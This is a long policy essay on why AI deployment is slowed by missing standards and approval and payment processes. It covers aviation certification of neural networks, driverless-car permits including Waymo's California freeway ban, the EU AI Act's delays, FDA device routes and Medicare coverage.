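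A plausible substitute can also be disastrously wrong. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. In a milder failure, the FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth, then withdrew that approval in 2011 when further trials had not shown that patients lived longer.

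Researchers can't trust a substitute measure until long trials have compared it with the outcome people care about. AI may quickly find promising substitutes in existing records, but if those records don't cover a new type of drug, the first few drugs of that type will still need long trials. This is a serious problem for treatments against ageing, because the obvious way to check any measure that is quicker than lifespan is to wait to see how long people live.

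The equivalent for driverless cars is simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of one of the drivers. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Road testing could not have produced that evidence as quickly or without risk. But people caused all of these crashes, so reconstructing them cannot reveal a mistake that only a computer would make. Engineers can simulate such a mistake only if they have already thought of it. Tests before release can also mislead badly, as they did with Epic's sepsis tool.

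Aviation has the most demanding version of this problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that a flight-control system may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Proving that by flying would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Manufacturers instead analyse how each function could fail and follow strict rules for writing and checking its software. This works for ordinary code because engineers can trace its behaviour line by line. They can't do that with neural networks, and mathematical proofs of a network's behaviour become impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons.

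Levy and Perl propose estimating the failure rate from large numbers of slightly altered inputs. On small networks, where an exact answer was available for comparison, the method came within 1 per cent of it in under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. The method's accuracy depends on the sample of inputs, and it does not cover deliberate attacks. It also requires an authority to decide what failure rate is acceptable, and Levy and Perl find that no major framework for regulating AI has set one. Without that number, a developer can't work out how many miles, patients or simulated cases would be enough, however many it can afford.

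## What happens where no rule for AI exists yet?

Levy and Perl could not find a major AI framework that specifies an acceptable failure rate, which is one example of a missing rule. Even a company with a working product, plenty of money and a regulator willing to review it may have no test that the product can pass.

When no standard exists, a company doesn't know which data to collect, so it may waste whatever it spends early. It could fly a test aircraft for 10,000 hours and then find that the finished rule requires evidence about the training data instead. A company waiting for a slow review can prepare in the meantime because it knows what its application must contain.

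A company can't simply commission a missing standard. Regulators often leave technical detail to committees of people from manufacturers, suppliers and the authorities themselves. The members circulate a draft, answer comments, vote, and revise until few serious objections remain. A rich company can help with the drafting by lending the committee engineers, but it can't buy the agreement of its competitors, who may suspect that the wording favours its product.

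Whether a company can deploy an AI product before a rule exists depends on whether the law requires approval first. An airline can't sell seats on an aircraft that no authority has approved, so the aircraft stays out of service until there is a rule for approving it. Most software is legal to sell unless a law forbids it, so companies can release it before any rule is written.

### How engineers certify aircraft software

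American and European regulators accept the same standard for aircraft software, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, such as "warn the crew if the aircraft is low and the wheels are up", then derive more detailed requirements for one computer, and then write the code. Every line of code has to trace back to a requirement, and every requirement needs a test.

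The engineers also measure which code their tests have run. If the tests never reach a line, either a test is missing or the line doesn't correspond to any requirement. The amount of checking depends on how serious a failure could be. Level A covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, while a failure at level D would be a minor problem for the crew.

Levy and Perl note that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified this way. That record is impressive, but it counts only cases where software failed to meet its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software largely followed Boeing's specification, which was itself dangerous.

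Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neural networks don't fit this method. A network learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as numbers that no engineer can match to particular requirements. Measuring how much of the software the tests have run is also useless, because every input runs through the whole network and a single test can therefore score 100 per cent.

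An engineer can still test whether the network gives good answers, but can't easily predict how it will behave on inputs that were in neither the training data nor the tests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, says on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

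### Two authorities and one committee

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to write general guidance before approving many products. It published its current AI roadmap in May 2023, a detailed guidance paper in March 2024 and its first formal rule proposal on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply that general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards those requirements in September.

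EASA is developing guidance faster than rules. In June 2026 it published a draft covering reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations where the responsible human may not be present. For now, it approves individual products under special conditions, and only if the machine-learning part is below levels A and B.

The FAA has started from products instead. According to Pham (2024), *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, an advisory committee told the agency to begin work on AI in 2022, and the agency started writing its roadmap in May 2023. The roadmap came out in 2024 without detailed certification rules. An applicant with a new kind of technology negotiates with the FAA over an "issue paper", which records what evidence the agency will accept for that project.

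Collins Aerospace went first, with a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude. The company chose it because little could go wrong. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so the network is at level D, and an ordinary program could already do the same calculation. Even so, Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year, according to its engineer Kyle Ford, who spoke on a panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025).

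Part of that year went into inventing a method that later applicants may be able to reuse, so approving the next simple network could take less time. But the FAA and Collins agreed on evidence for a network whose mistakes waste some fuel, and they learned much less about how to approve one that flies the aircraft.

A permanent standard is supposed to come from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The committee has existed since 2019. Its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), show that the committee took until April 2021 to publish a list of the problems and until December 2024 to publish a set of definitions. The first ballot on the standard itself ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments.

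The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, but by August the target was June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December and another meeting on the 7th. Three supporting reports, including one on worked examples, are due in mid-2027.

The first edition will also leave out the hardest cases. It will cover only networks trained on labelled examples before installation and fixed afterwards, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B, which include flight controls.

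More staff would probably get through 1,800 comments faster, but it is less clear how they would help resolve disagreements between the authorities. EASA wants one standard for both aircraft and air traffic control, in time for its own rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a network, and would prefer measurements of the finished network. Each position is reasonable, and a manufacturer that wants to sell worldwide needs both authorities to accept the result.

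Some of the delay comes from unanswered engineering questions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report for the American government, still finds uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. The research ran from 2021 to 2024, and the report appeared in June 2026.

### An air taxi with billions of dollars

Joby Aviation, a Californian company, shows what heavy spending can do when a product fits no existing category. The missing rules were for the aircraft itself, an electric air taxi that takes off like a helicopter and then flies on wings. A pilot flies it, so Joby hasn't had to wait for the machine-learning standard. Joby's separate autonomy system does use machine learning for three functions, including spotting obstacles.

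The air taxi developer Joby had raised $720 million by January 2020, according to Joby Aviation (2020). The FAA at first planned to treat Joby's aircraft as a small aeroplane with extra conditions. In May 2022 it instead put air taxis in a special class called powered lift, for which it had no general airworthiness standards. It published the criteria for Joby's model in March 2024, and in October it published rules for training pilots and operating powered-lift aircraft.

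eVTOL News' *Joby Aviation S4 (production prototype)* reports that Joby had raised more than $2.25 billion by June 2024. That October, Toyota promised another $500 million, partly to support certification, which would bring its total investment to $894 million (Toyota, 2024). Joby could not have used this money to get the criteria sooner, but it could design and fly prototypes while the FAA wrote them.

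Money became more useful once the criteria existed. In November 2025, Joby switched on the first of several aircraft it was building for the FAA's own flight tests (*Joby Reports Third Quarter 2025 Financial Results*, 2025). At the end of June 2026, it had $2.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, five aircraft flying and 12 more in production (Urban Air Mobility News, *Joby Aviation publishes latest financial results and certification update*, 2026). The company expected to spend about $400 million in the second half of the year, a rate it could sustain for almost three years, so a lack of money was not holding it up.

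In the summer Joby was still "on track" for commercial flights by the end of 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*. In November it postponed its first flights with paying passengers to 2027. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) notes that Joby had previously aimed to start in 2025.

FAA pilots are due to train on the aircraft in the first half of 2027, while Joby finishes its own tests. The flights that count towards certification come next and usually take six to 18 months. If they begin in the middle of 2027, they should end between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Joby plans to fly several aircraft at once to shorten this step. It has not announced a date for the certificate itself, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*.

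The missing category can't explain all of the delay. When the latest date slipped, the criteria had been public for more than two years and Joby still had tests of its own to finish. Building a new kind of aircraft is hard, and companies that need investors tend to announce optimistic dates.

Political support has made only a small difference so far. A federal pilot programme lets companies fly air taxis before full certification, and Joby has used it for demonstrations in Texas and Florida. But Joby says the programme allows paying passengers only after FAA pilots begin the certification flights, which are the main remaining step.

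### Driverless cars under two sets of rules

In the United States, a federal agency, NHTSA, sets the standards for how manufacturers build cars, and the states decide who or what may drive them. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet those standards, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale.

No federal standard covers how well a computer must drive, so a company needs no federal permission to add sensors and software to an ordinary car. Waymo has built its service this way, using cars that still have steering wheels.

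A car without a steering wheel or pedals, by contrast, needs an exemption, because many of the standards assume a human driver. Congress capped these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. Nuro, which made small delivery vehicles, applied in October 2018 and got the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle in February 2020. General Motors asked for one in January 2018 and later withdrew the request. It asked again in February 2022 for a different vehicle, and still had no decision when it cancelled that vehicle in July 2024, even though it had plenty of money for lawyers.

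The cap is a bigger problem for business than for safety evidence. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, 2,500 cars driving day and night would cover 275 million miles in about six months. But Waymo's entire fleet was about that size in late 2025, and a manufacturer can't easily justify a production line for so few cars. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to raise the cap in stages to 100,000, as the industry wanted, but the Senate never passed its version.

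State rules vary much more. Arizona welcomed driverless cars with few conditions, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Those few conditions had also let Uber test there until March 2018, when one of its cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver on board wasn't paying attention. California requires a permit at each step. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry paying passengers.

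| Date | Waymo's path through California |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | A state law orders the DMV to write rules by January 2015 |
| September 2014 | The DMV permits tests with a human at the wheel, by Google's project that later became Waymo |
| April 2018 | Rules for cars with nobody at the wheel take effect, and Waymo applies |
| October 2018 | Waymo gets the first permit to test such cars |
| September 2021 | The DMV allows commercial use with a safety driver |
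| August 2023 | The commission allows paid rides with nobody at the wheel in San Francisco |
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| November 2026 | The DMV bars its driverless cars from freeways |

Writing the driverless rules took the DMV far longer than applying them. It finished the rules more than three years late, then took about six months to decide on Waymo's application. But much of the delay in writing the rules probably made little difference to Waymo, which didn't begin running cars with nobody at the wheel on Arizona's public roads until late 2017.

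The next five years are harder to interpret. Waymo could carry the public without a driver near Phoenix almost three years before it could charge for such rides in San Francisco. Permits accounted for some of that gap, but San Francisco is also much harder to drive in than a Phoenix suburb.

The lack of a rule closed California's market to driverless lorries. The state's 2018 rules left out heavy vehicles, so when the company Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, it had no permit to apply for in California.

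### Permission can be withdrawn

On 11 November 2026, a year after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, the California DMV withdrew the company's permission to drive on freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that earlier corrective measures had not satisfied the agency. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, so the company can't keep testing empty cars there.

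Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. The order applied only to California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in 2026.

Waymo's good safety record on ordinary streets didn't prevent the ban. The cars kept mishandling one rare situation, and the DMV had good reason to act before one of them hit a road worker. The case also shows that a company can lose access much faster than it gains it, since Waymo needed years to gain access to freeways and lost it within days of the order.

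The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Spending can help directly here, because Waymo can pay engineers to improve how its cars recognise roadworks, but the DMV will decide when the improvement is good enough.

### Europe's rule that came before its standards

The European Union passed a general AI law before anyone had written the technical standards to go with it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets special requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

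The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep records, provide for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust, but it doesn't specify how accurate the system must be. For most of the listed uses, the maker assesses its own system, with no outside inspector. Legal scholars cited by Levy and Perl have criticised this reliance on self-certification.

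Standards were meant to fill in the detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. Where no standard exists, a company can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what "robust" means and defend its answer if an authority disagrees. Makers of some biometric systems must also bring in an outside assessor when there is no standard.

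In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver AI standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that date by a wide margin. In October 2025 they tried to catch up by giving the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and allowing some standards to skip a final vote, which saves time but gives up some consensus.

The duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused. Four months later, it proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. Its plan tied the start of the duties to when the standards became available, with a final deadline. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and in 2026 they settled on December 2027 for the listed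 uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties could therefore still begin before all the standards exist.

For hiring or credit software, the delay made deployment easier. A company could keep selling its product for another 16 months without meeting the new duties, though privacy and discrimination law still applied. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, some of them permanently. Although the law didn't prevent deployment, some banks and employers may have held back because they didn't know what the final standards would require.

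The delay helped medical device makers much less, because their devices still needed approval under Europe's device law. It spared them some extra work but didn't let them sell any sooner. In aviation, EASA is writing its AI rules partly to bring the Act's requirements into aviation law. Postponing duties elsewhere doesn't give aircraft makers a way to certify a neural network.

### What moved the dates

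The four delays below had very different effects on what a company could do in the meantime.

| What was late | Earlier date | Later date | What a company could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation standard for machine learning | End of 2025 | End of 2026, still a draft in early December | Negotiate approval for less critical functions |
| Joby's first paying passengers | 2025 | 2027 | Fly tests and demonstrations |
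| California's rules for cars with nobody at the wheel | January 2015 | April 2018 | Test with a human at the wheel, or go to Arizona |
| EU duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | Sell the product under existing law |

None of these cases clearly shows a company's spending bringing a rule forward. Joby and General Motors both had the money to wait and to argue their case, and both waited. Spending did help companies prepare for new rules. Waymo could apply in the month California's driverless rules took effect because it had been developing its cars for years, and Joby can offer the FAA several aircraft at once.

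Lobbying has a mixed record. European companies got most of the delay they asked for, but the late standards had already given the Commission a good reason to grant it. Nobody can tell how much the companies' letter added. American carmakers failed to get the exemption cap raised in 2017. This may be because postponing a duty, which only requires lawmakers to change a date, is easier than agreeing on a new permission.

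Making a rule a political priority can also speed it up if its content is mostly settled. The FAA proposed its rules for air taxi pilots and operations in June 2023, the U.S. Congress told it in May 2024 to finish them within months, and it did so that October. Congress could try something similar for machine learning. A bill before Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving its issue papers and using industry standards as much as possible, which might save the next company in Collins's position some months.

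A deadline set by Congress would do little for a neural network that controls an aircraft, because engineers don't yet agree on what evidence would show that such a network is safe enough. If Congress ordered the FAA to publish a test by a certain date, the FAA would have to choose between a test that few networks could pass and one that might let a dangerous network through. Research is more likely to shorten the wait. One EASA project, for example, studied how to check that training data covers the conditions an aircraft will meet and that a network copes with unfamiliar inputs. Governments and companies can pay for more such work, but they can't know how long it will take to convince both EASA and the FAA.

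## From clearance to routine use in medicine and in ordinary business

Makers of medical AI have been able to get regulatory permission for decades, while aircraft makers are still waiting for a standard that covers neural networks. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list of AI devices from September 1995 to June 2026. The agency granted 18 in 2016, 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026.

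Those figures overstate the number of products because each new version can get its own entry. The company Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries for six products. Alshahrani puts the number of distinct devices at 1,195. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and similar machines with AI built in, often to reduce noise in the image or position the patient. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use a device, since it records only permission to sell it.

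### The FDA's three routes

Heartflow used both the 510(k) and De Novo routes, which are for devices with low or moderate risk. Under 510(k), the device must have the same purpose as one already on sale, called the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. De Novo is for devices with no predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

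Almost all medical AI takes the 510(k) route, which is the fastest. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) measured review times for 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal et al., 2026) did the same for 952 devices from 1995 to 2024.

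| Route | AI authorisations to June 2026 | Median review, 1995–2024 | Median review, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days (only four devices) | None in the sample |

The 2024 times run from submission to decision, so they include any time the company spent answering questions. Individual reviews took from 23 to 887 days. The medians may shift a little as the FDA adds late entries to its list. Alshahrani used a newer copy of the list and found 235 authorisations for 2024.

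The FDA seems to have prevented a long queue. AI authorisations grew by about 35 per cent a year from 2016 to 2025, yet the median 510(k) review in 2024 took only 17 days longer than the median for the whole period. Companies' application fees may have helped by paying for more reviewers.

The 510(k) route is fast partly because it requires less evidence. A product can qualify as equivalent to an older one, called a predicate, even if nobody has shown that either improves patients' health. More than a third of the predicates for the 2024 devices didn't use AI. Only 29 per cent of that year's public summaries reported both the share of sick patients the software detects and the share of healthy ones it correctly clears. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a registered clinical trial for only 27 of their 952 devices, although makers don't always list one. Insurers and hospitals may then want evidence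 that the FDA didn't require, so some of the wait comes after clearance.

### One new category and 85 followers

Heartflow's De Novo grant created a device category that sped up the review of a later version of the company's own product. Aboy, Crespo and Stern explain in *Beyond the 510(k)* (2024) that competitors can also use such a category by citing the original device as their predicate, and that they often need no clinical data of their own.

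In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that looks for a blocked artery on brain scans and alerts the stroke team. By June 2026, 27 manufacturers had received 85 further clearances in the same category. By then, 22 of the 40 De Novo grants for AI had led to a total of 181 later clearances. Most of the grants that had not led to any were recent, and 16 of the 19 made before 2023 had led to at least one. Based on median waits in 2024, a later product waits about seven months less than the first in its category did.

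The first company gets little reward for this. A company that develops a new drug usually gets some years in which nobody can rely on its trial data to sell a copy, but the De Novo route offers no such protection. Aboy and colleagues suggest that this could discourage companies from going first, especially in software, which rivals can copy quickly and cheaply. A company may prefer to wait for a competitor to open the category, or to describe its product as less novel than it is. Public money could be unusually effective here, because paying for the first study in a category would save time for every company that followed.

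### Products still waiting for Medicare

After clearance, someone still has to pay for the product. The Stanford study by Sexton and colleagues started with 281 novel devices and tests. Medicare does not pay directly for 110 of them, such as surgical supplies that hospitals buy out of their general payments. Another 107 could use existing billing codes and coverage. The study measured the waits for the remaining 64 products, 44 per cent of which had at least nominal coverage by the end of 2022.

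"Nominal" is a low standard. A product met it if it had a national coverage decision, favourable decisions from three of Medicare's seven regional contractors, or its own billing code. Of the 28 products that met the standard, 22 had obtained a new code and 14 had an explicit coverage decision, with eight having both.

The study's median wait of 5.7 years covers all 64 products, including the 36 that were still waiting for coverage. Sexton and colleagues calculated it with the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. A product that the FDA authorised in December 2019 and that was still waiting three years later counts as having waited at least three years, then drops out of the calculation. The median is the point at which the estimated chance of having coverage reaches 50 per cent. Counting only the 28 products that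 got coverage would have given a median of under three years, because 18 of them got it within that time.

This is the right way to treat unfinished waits, but the estimate is uncertain. Only products authorised before late April 2017 could have been followed for 5.7 years, so the figure depends on a small group and assumes that later products would take about as long. The 90 per cent confidence interval starts at 4.4 years, and there were too few data to set an upper limit.

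The study's five-year coverage rates for large and small firms are probably both too low. They are simple shares of all the products, so a product from 2019 counts as uncovered at five years even though it had been followed for less than five years.

### What a faster review would save

Suppose the FDA takes 12 months to review a novel device, which is close to the De Novo median, and Medicare coverage takes another 68 months (5.7 years). The path from application to coverage is then about 80 months. Halving the review time would save 6 months, or 7.5 per cent of the total, while halving the wait for coverage would save 34 months.

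The total is rough because it adds medians from two different samples, but even if coverage took 4.4 years, halving the review would shorten the path by only 9 per cent. The total also leaves out the trial before the application and the hospital's decision after coverage, so the review is an even smaller part of the full path.

Most AI tools use the 510(k) route instead of this path, and the Stanford sample included only four such devices before exclusions. A tool that fits an existing code might go from application to first paid use in well under a year, while one that fits no code may never get a separate payment.

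### Codes, checks, contracts and blame

The second situation is common. Changaris and Niameh (2026) write in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* that most AI tools remain outside the payment system because their outputs, such as a warning that a patient is at risk, generally match no billing code. Medical societies have to campaign for a new code before it can be created, and review and publication then take 12 to 15 months, according to Sexton and colleagues. In 2026 Medicare identified 36 codes as covering clinical software that analyses data with algorithms, according to MedDeviceGuide, a reference site for device makers. That is very few compared with 1,195 distinct devices, even though one code can cover several products and a scanner with built-in AI doesn't need its own.

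A hospital can still buy a tool that has no billing code if it saves staff time or gets patients home sooner. But if the tool prevents a heart attack six years from now, the hospital has to pay for it today, while most of the savings go to whoever insures the patient then.

Before relying on an AI tool, a careful hospital tests it on its own patients, because its patients and scanners may differ from those in the maker's study. Suppose the software looks for a condition that appears on one scan in 100. The hospital needs about 10,000 scans to see how the software handles 100 real cases. At 50 scans a day, collecting them from new patients would take more than six months. Stored scans could supply them within days if the hospital pays specialists to check the answers. Learning whether doctors respond sensibly to the alerts takes longer because it requires live use.

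Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey in which 65 per cent of hospitals had predictive models, many of which never go through FDA review. Only 61 per cent of those hospitals had checked the models' accuracy on their own data. Local testing doesn't delay the hospitals that skip it, but they risk relying on an inaccurate model, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool.

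In the same survey, 79 per cent of the hospitals with predictive models got them from their records software supplier. A hospital that turns on a feature in a system it already owns avoids most of the work of a separate purchase, such as security checks, a new contract and connecting the tool to patients' records. Changaris and Niameh expect well-funded hospital groups to adopt AI first because the buyer pays for setup and monitoring. Grants could therefore help rural clinics and community health centres buy AI sooner.

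Uncertainty about liability is harder to resolve with money. In an American malpractice case, the court asks whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have. A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from a new program, or overrules a right one, has little established practice to point to. The maker can offer to cover some of the hospital's losses, but it can't buy settled case law. Changaris and Niameh propose that a clinician review each output and record what they did about it. That makes it clearer who is responsible, but every case still takes a clinician's time.

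### How much hospitals use cleared tools

The best direct evidence comes from insurance claims. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to medical AI. By then the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices. Only two uses had more than 10,000 claims each: assessing coronary artery disease, as Heartflow's software does, and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Use was much more likely in cities, richer areas and places with a teaching hospital.

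Claims data exclude tools that hospitals use without billing for them, which probably include most AI built into scanners. The data are also more than three years old, and the number of authorised devices has grown greatly since. Still, they suggest that a few products accounted for most of the billed use. Heartflow's software is one of the successes, even though its share of coronary CT scans may look modest.

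### What Medicare changed in 2025 and 2026

Medicare has paid for individual AI products since about 2020. Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, describe the first billing code specific to AI, for the diabetic eye test, and the first add-on payment, for stroke software from Viz.ai. The add-on gave a hospital up to $1,040 on top of its usual payment for treating a stroke. By 2022, Medicare was paying for at least eight AI devices.

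Medicare still had no settled way to pay for software in general. Its formulas for doctors' costs count staff time, supplies and equipment, and an algorithm fits none of these well. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) recounts that CMS asked the public in July 2025 how it should pay for such software. A year later, CMS proposed a category called Software as a Medical Service in its 2027 rules for outpatient hospitals and doctors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as the agency's first attempt to pay for clinical software as a category of its own, instead of including the cost in the payment for another procedure.

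For outpatient hospitals, the proposal would temporarily place the software in payment groups for new technology and add a marker to track claims, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. Some of the 36 listed codes would keep their current status, so being listed would not guarantee separate payment. CMS issued its final rules for 2027 in early November 2026. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reports that the outpatient rule kept its main contested changes in a milder form. If the software category takes effect as proposed, hospitals could first use it in January 2027, about 18 months after CMS asked for ideas.

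Add-on payments for hospital inpatients are about to become harder to get. The FDA gives some promising products "breakthrough" status, which previously let their makers obtain an add-on without showing a substantial clinical improvement. California Hospital Association's *Summary of FY 2027 IPPS LTCH Final Rule* (2026) confirms that CMS is ending this route, and the Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* dates the changes to add-on payments to 1 October 2027. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *CMS and FDA Propose Major Changes for Breakthrough Devices* (2026), expects makers of these devices to need more evidence as a result.

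The RAPID pathway would let the most novel devices get national coverage much sooner, but it would do little for most medical AI. CMS proposes to admit a 510(k) device only if its main predicate went through De Novo within the previous 18 months. The maker would also have to plan a trial that includes Medicare patients and measures their health, which few AI companies have done. High-risk devices would wait about 90 days after authorisation for a final decision, a month longer than moderate-risk ones. CMS has paused an earlier fast route for new candidates, which must use the ordinary routes until RAPID takes effect.

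Under both the add-on and RAPID changes, a device needs stronger proof that it helps patients, and RAPID provides a quicker decision in return. That trade is sensible for Medicare, but a company that has to run a longer trial may lose some of the time it saves. The software category matters more for a typical AI tool, whose evidence is a small study of old scans, because it could lead to payment without a new trial.

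### Businesses that need no permission

Most ordinary businesses can start using AI without asking a regulator or an insurer. If approval were the main obstacle to AI, they should be far ahead of medicine in using it. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, it is above 60 per cent.

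Surveys of workers give a higher figure than the Census Bureau's, which counts a two-person shop the same as a bank with thousands of staff. Some employees also use AI without their employer's approval. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as in its previous survey.

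These figures suggest that regulators aren't responsible for most of the delay. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, three-quarters of businesses still don't use AI, and most companies that responded to McKinsey's survey see no effect on profit. Without FDA review, hospitals would still have to do the same work that is slow for businesses, and more of it, because they need to be surer that the software is right.

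The comparison is imperfect. A barber may have little use for AI, so low adoption among such firms doesn't mean that anything is holding them back. Other firms may have tried AI and found that it couldn't do the job, which was Patel's objection to blaming slow diffusion. The gap between industries is more informative. Neither computing firms nor restaurants need permission to use a chatbot, so the difference in adoption must come from something else, such as how much of the work is done on a screen and how many of the staff can set up the software.

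*It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes slow adoption to the work of fitting AI into a firm. Outside software development, few products work well as soon as a company subscribes to them. To use AI, a factory often needs custom software, new hardware and changes to how people work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt slowly, although the commentary offers little new data.

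Government still causes part of the delay in medicine, but mostly through decisions about payment. A hospital that buys AI software may have to wait years for Medicare to decide whether to pay for its use, while a law firm that buys AI software simply keeps whatever money it saves.

### Where a subsidy would help

American hospitals adopted electronic health records quickly when a 2009 law, the HITECH Act, paid them to use the software. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The two groups differ in other ways, but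 a gap that large is good evidence that direct payment can speed up purchasing.

Paying for early use of AI could also help a tool become common enough to qualify for a permanent billing code, but the committee work would still take 12 to 15 months.

Parikh and Helmchen point out that a fixed fee per use rewards hospitals for running software on patients who don't need it, because it can run automatically on every scan at almost no extra cost. The cost of running it also tends to fall while the fee stays the same. They suggest paying for better results, or adding a payment for two or three years while Medicare collects data and then folding the cost into the normal rate. They also suggest a prize that a payer promises in advance for the first product to solve a stated problem. A prize would encourage companies to build the product, but hospitals would still have to learn to use it.

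Reorganising the coverage process may shorten the wait for coverage more than subsidies would. Among the products that Sexton and colleagues followed, 56 per cent of laboratory tests had coverage after five years, compared with 27 per cent of diagnostic devices. One possible reason is that a single programme evaluates molecular tests for several Medicare regions at once, while a device maker may have to persuade each regional contractor separately. A similar programme for clinical software would need money for expert staff, but Medicare would have to set it up.

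CSIS proposes giving universities more generous federal research funding in return for training young people to install AI at local firms. This would at least direct money to the slow part of the work. Nobody has tested whether it would speed up adoption, and newcomers to a company may take a long time to learn how it really runs.

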